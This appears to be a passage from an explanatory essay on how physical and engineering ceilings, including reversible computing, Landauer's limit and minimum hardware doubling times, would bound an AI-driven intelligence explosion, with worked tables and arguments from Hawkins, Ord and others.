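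A reversible chip running at half speed performs half as many operations per second, and each one takes half the energy, so the chip needs a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the original amount of work for half the power, as Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible computing company Vaire, explained to FirstPrinciples. Reducing the power a thousandfold would take a thousand times as many chips, each a thousand times slower. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), AI is the most promising use because AI systems already divide their calculations among many processors. Cooler chips could also sit closer together, which would shorten the distances data must travel.

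Reversible computing could get past Landauer's limit, but it would add researchers to the hardware loop without making them faster. It is also poor value at present prices. On the H100's figures, a second chip would cost another $30,000 and save only $1,500 of electricity over five years. Slow reversible chips would make economic sense if chips became very cheap compared with power, or if a company couldn't get more power at any price.

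### How far reversible chips have come

According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, in an August 2025 test Vaire's Ice River chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, said it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports a similar result, in which an adder circuit did 1.41 times as much work with the same energy, a 29% saving.

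The test was modest in other ways. Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*) that the company had kept the logic simple and unoptimized to concentrate on the power supply. The chip uses a 22nm process, several generations older than those used for leading AI chips. Vaire's second design concentrates more on logic, but in April 2026 Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proof of concept rather than commercial products.

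DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen earlier research programmes that made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips performed as expected, but none led to a commercially useful system. DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle was the inductors, the coils that store the recycled energy between operations. A reversible chip draws about as much power as an ordinary one and then returns most of it, so the coils have to absorb and release a lot of energy billions of times a second while losing little.

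Superconducting inductors could do this, because they have very little resistance and store more energy in the same space. DeBenedictis calculates that a single layer of them would be enough for some of the chips that control quantum computers, which already operate at very low temperatures. A leading AI chip would need hundreds of layers. Reversible computing therefore seems unlikely to replace ordinary AI chips soon, at least at the pace of human researchers.

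### Twenty doublings

How long an explosion could last depends on how much room for improvement is left and how long each generation of hardware takes. Six orders of magnitude is about 20 doublings. In Yudkowsky's halving series, all 20 take about four years, and the twentieth takes two minutes, which is too short for any factory to make a new generation of chips.

Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, and the other 16 take three months each, for a total of 7.75 years. If the minimum is one year, the total is 21 years. The next table compares these results with those for two other ceilings.

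| Shortest possible doubling | 7 doublings (current kind of chip) | 20 doublings (Landauer's limit) | 37 doublings (and more chips on Earth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 3.97 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 3 months | 4.5 years | 7.75 years | 12 years |
| 1 year | 8 years | 21 years | 38 years |
| 2 years (the old pace) | 14 years | 40 years | 74 years |

Without a minimum doubling time, going from 7 doublings to 37 adds only 11 days. Even Lloyd's 40 orders of magnitude would fit into the same four years, but the last doubling would take about 10^−32 seconds, far less than light needs to cross an atomic nucleus. With a minimum of three months, those 30 extra doublings add seven and a half years.

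It is hard to say what the shortest doubling time allowed by physics is. Forethought notes that fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brain power, within days. This shows that computing devices can be copied quickly, though a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can. Forethought considers it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double in about a day, which would be 100 times as fast as recent progress. It is less sure that chip technology could improve at that pace. In the 20-doubling example, a minimum doubling time of one day would add only about nine days to the original four years.

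All these totals assume that growth continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling. It would more likely slow down on the way. Ord suggests an equation of the kind that biologists use for growing populations:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where A is capability and K is the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is 12.5% below its original value when capability is three doublings below the ceiling, and 50% below it when one doubling remains. The slowdown therefore mainly affects the last three doublings. That makes little difference if there are 20, but three doublings are a large part of seven.

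### Whether a ceiling rules out an explosion

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the handheld computer company Palm and later a brain theorist, argues that self-improving machines would run into limits on the size and speed of computers. He thinks they would only bring technology to the same endpoint a bit sooner, without a singularity. Hutter and Chalmers accept that limits exist but think they are far enough above today's machines and human brains to leave plenty of room for an explosion.

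Hawkins is right that there can be no mathematical singularity, because any ceiling rules one out. His phrase "a bit sooner" is fair for some of the numbers in the table but not for others. With 20 doublings and a minimum doubling time of three months, computers become a million times as powerful in less than eight years instead of 40, which most people would call an explosion. His description fits well if there are only seven doublings and the minimum is one year, since computers then become 128 times as powerful in eight years instead of 14.

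The ultimate limits alone therefore don't answer Hawkins. Lloyd's calculation shows that known physics permits much faster computers, but he says that nobody may ever manage to build them. The case for a hardware explosion is stronger if machines can find a replacement for the current kind of chip and learn to manufacture it.

Ord lists several ceilings that AI could reach, many of them well below the ultimate limits:

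- Intelligence itself may have a maximum. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, would lose some unfair games and could not predict every chaotic system.
- A given amount of matter and energy may support only so much intelligence.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than another kind of program on the same computers.
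- The available training data may lack important information, especially skills that people can't easily put into words.
- The first AI in the series may have weaknesses that stop its progress before it reaches any of these ceilings.

The third ceiling matters most for the hardware loop, and the fourth and fifth could keep faster computers from producing better research. Ord warns that people often assume an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence, and then imagine the AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If a lower ceiling stops an explosion first, different explosions could end at very different levels.

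Sandberg also describes a possible limit on knowledge itself. If there are only finitely many useful facts to discover, knowledge eventually levels off, however many computers are available. Nobody knows how many useful facts there are, so we can't tell whether the limit is near.

If silicon reached its ceiling, a new technology could take over, as Kurzweil expects, and keep the loop going, but the loop would slow down until that technology was ready. Reversible computing took 52 years to get from Bennett's paper to Ice River. After seven doublings of speed, researchers would think 128 times as fast as humans and could do 52 years of thinking in about five months. But if DeBenedictis is right about the inductors, better thinking would not have been enough, because someone also had to make materials that could store the energy.
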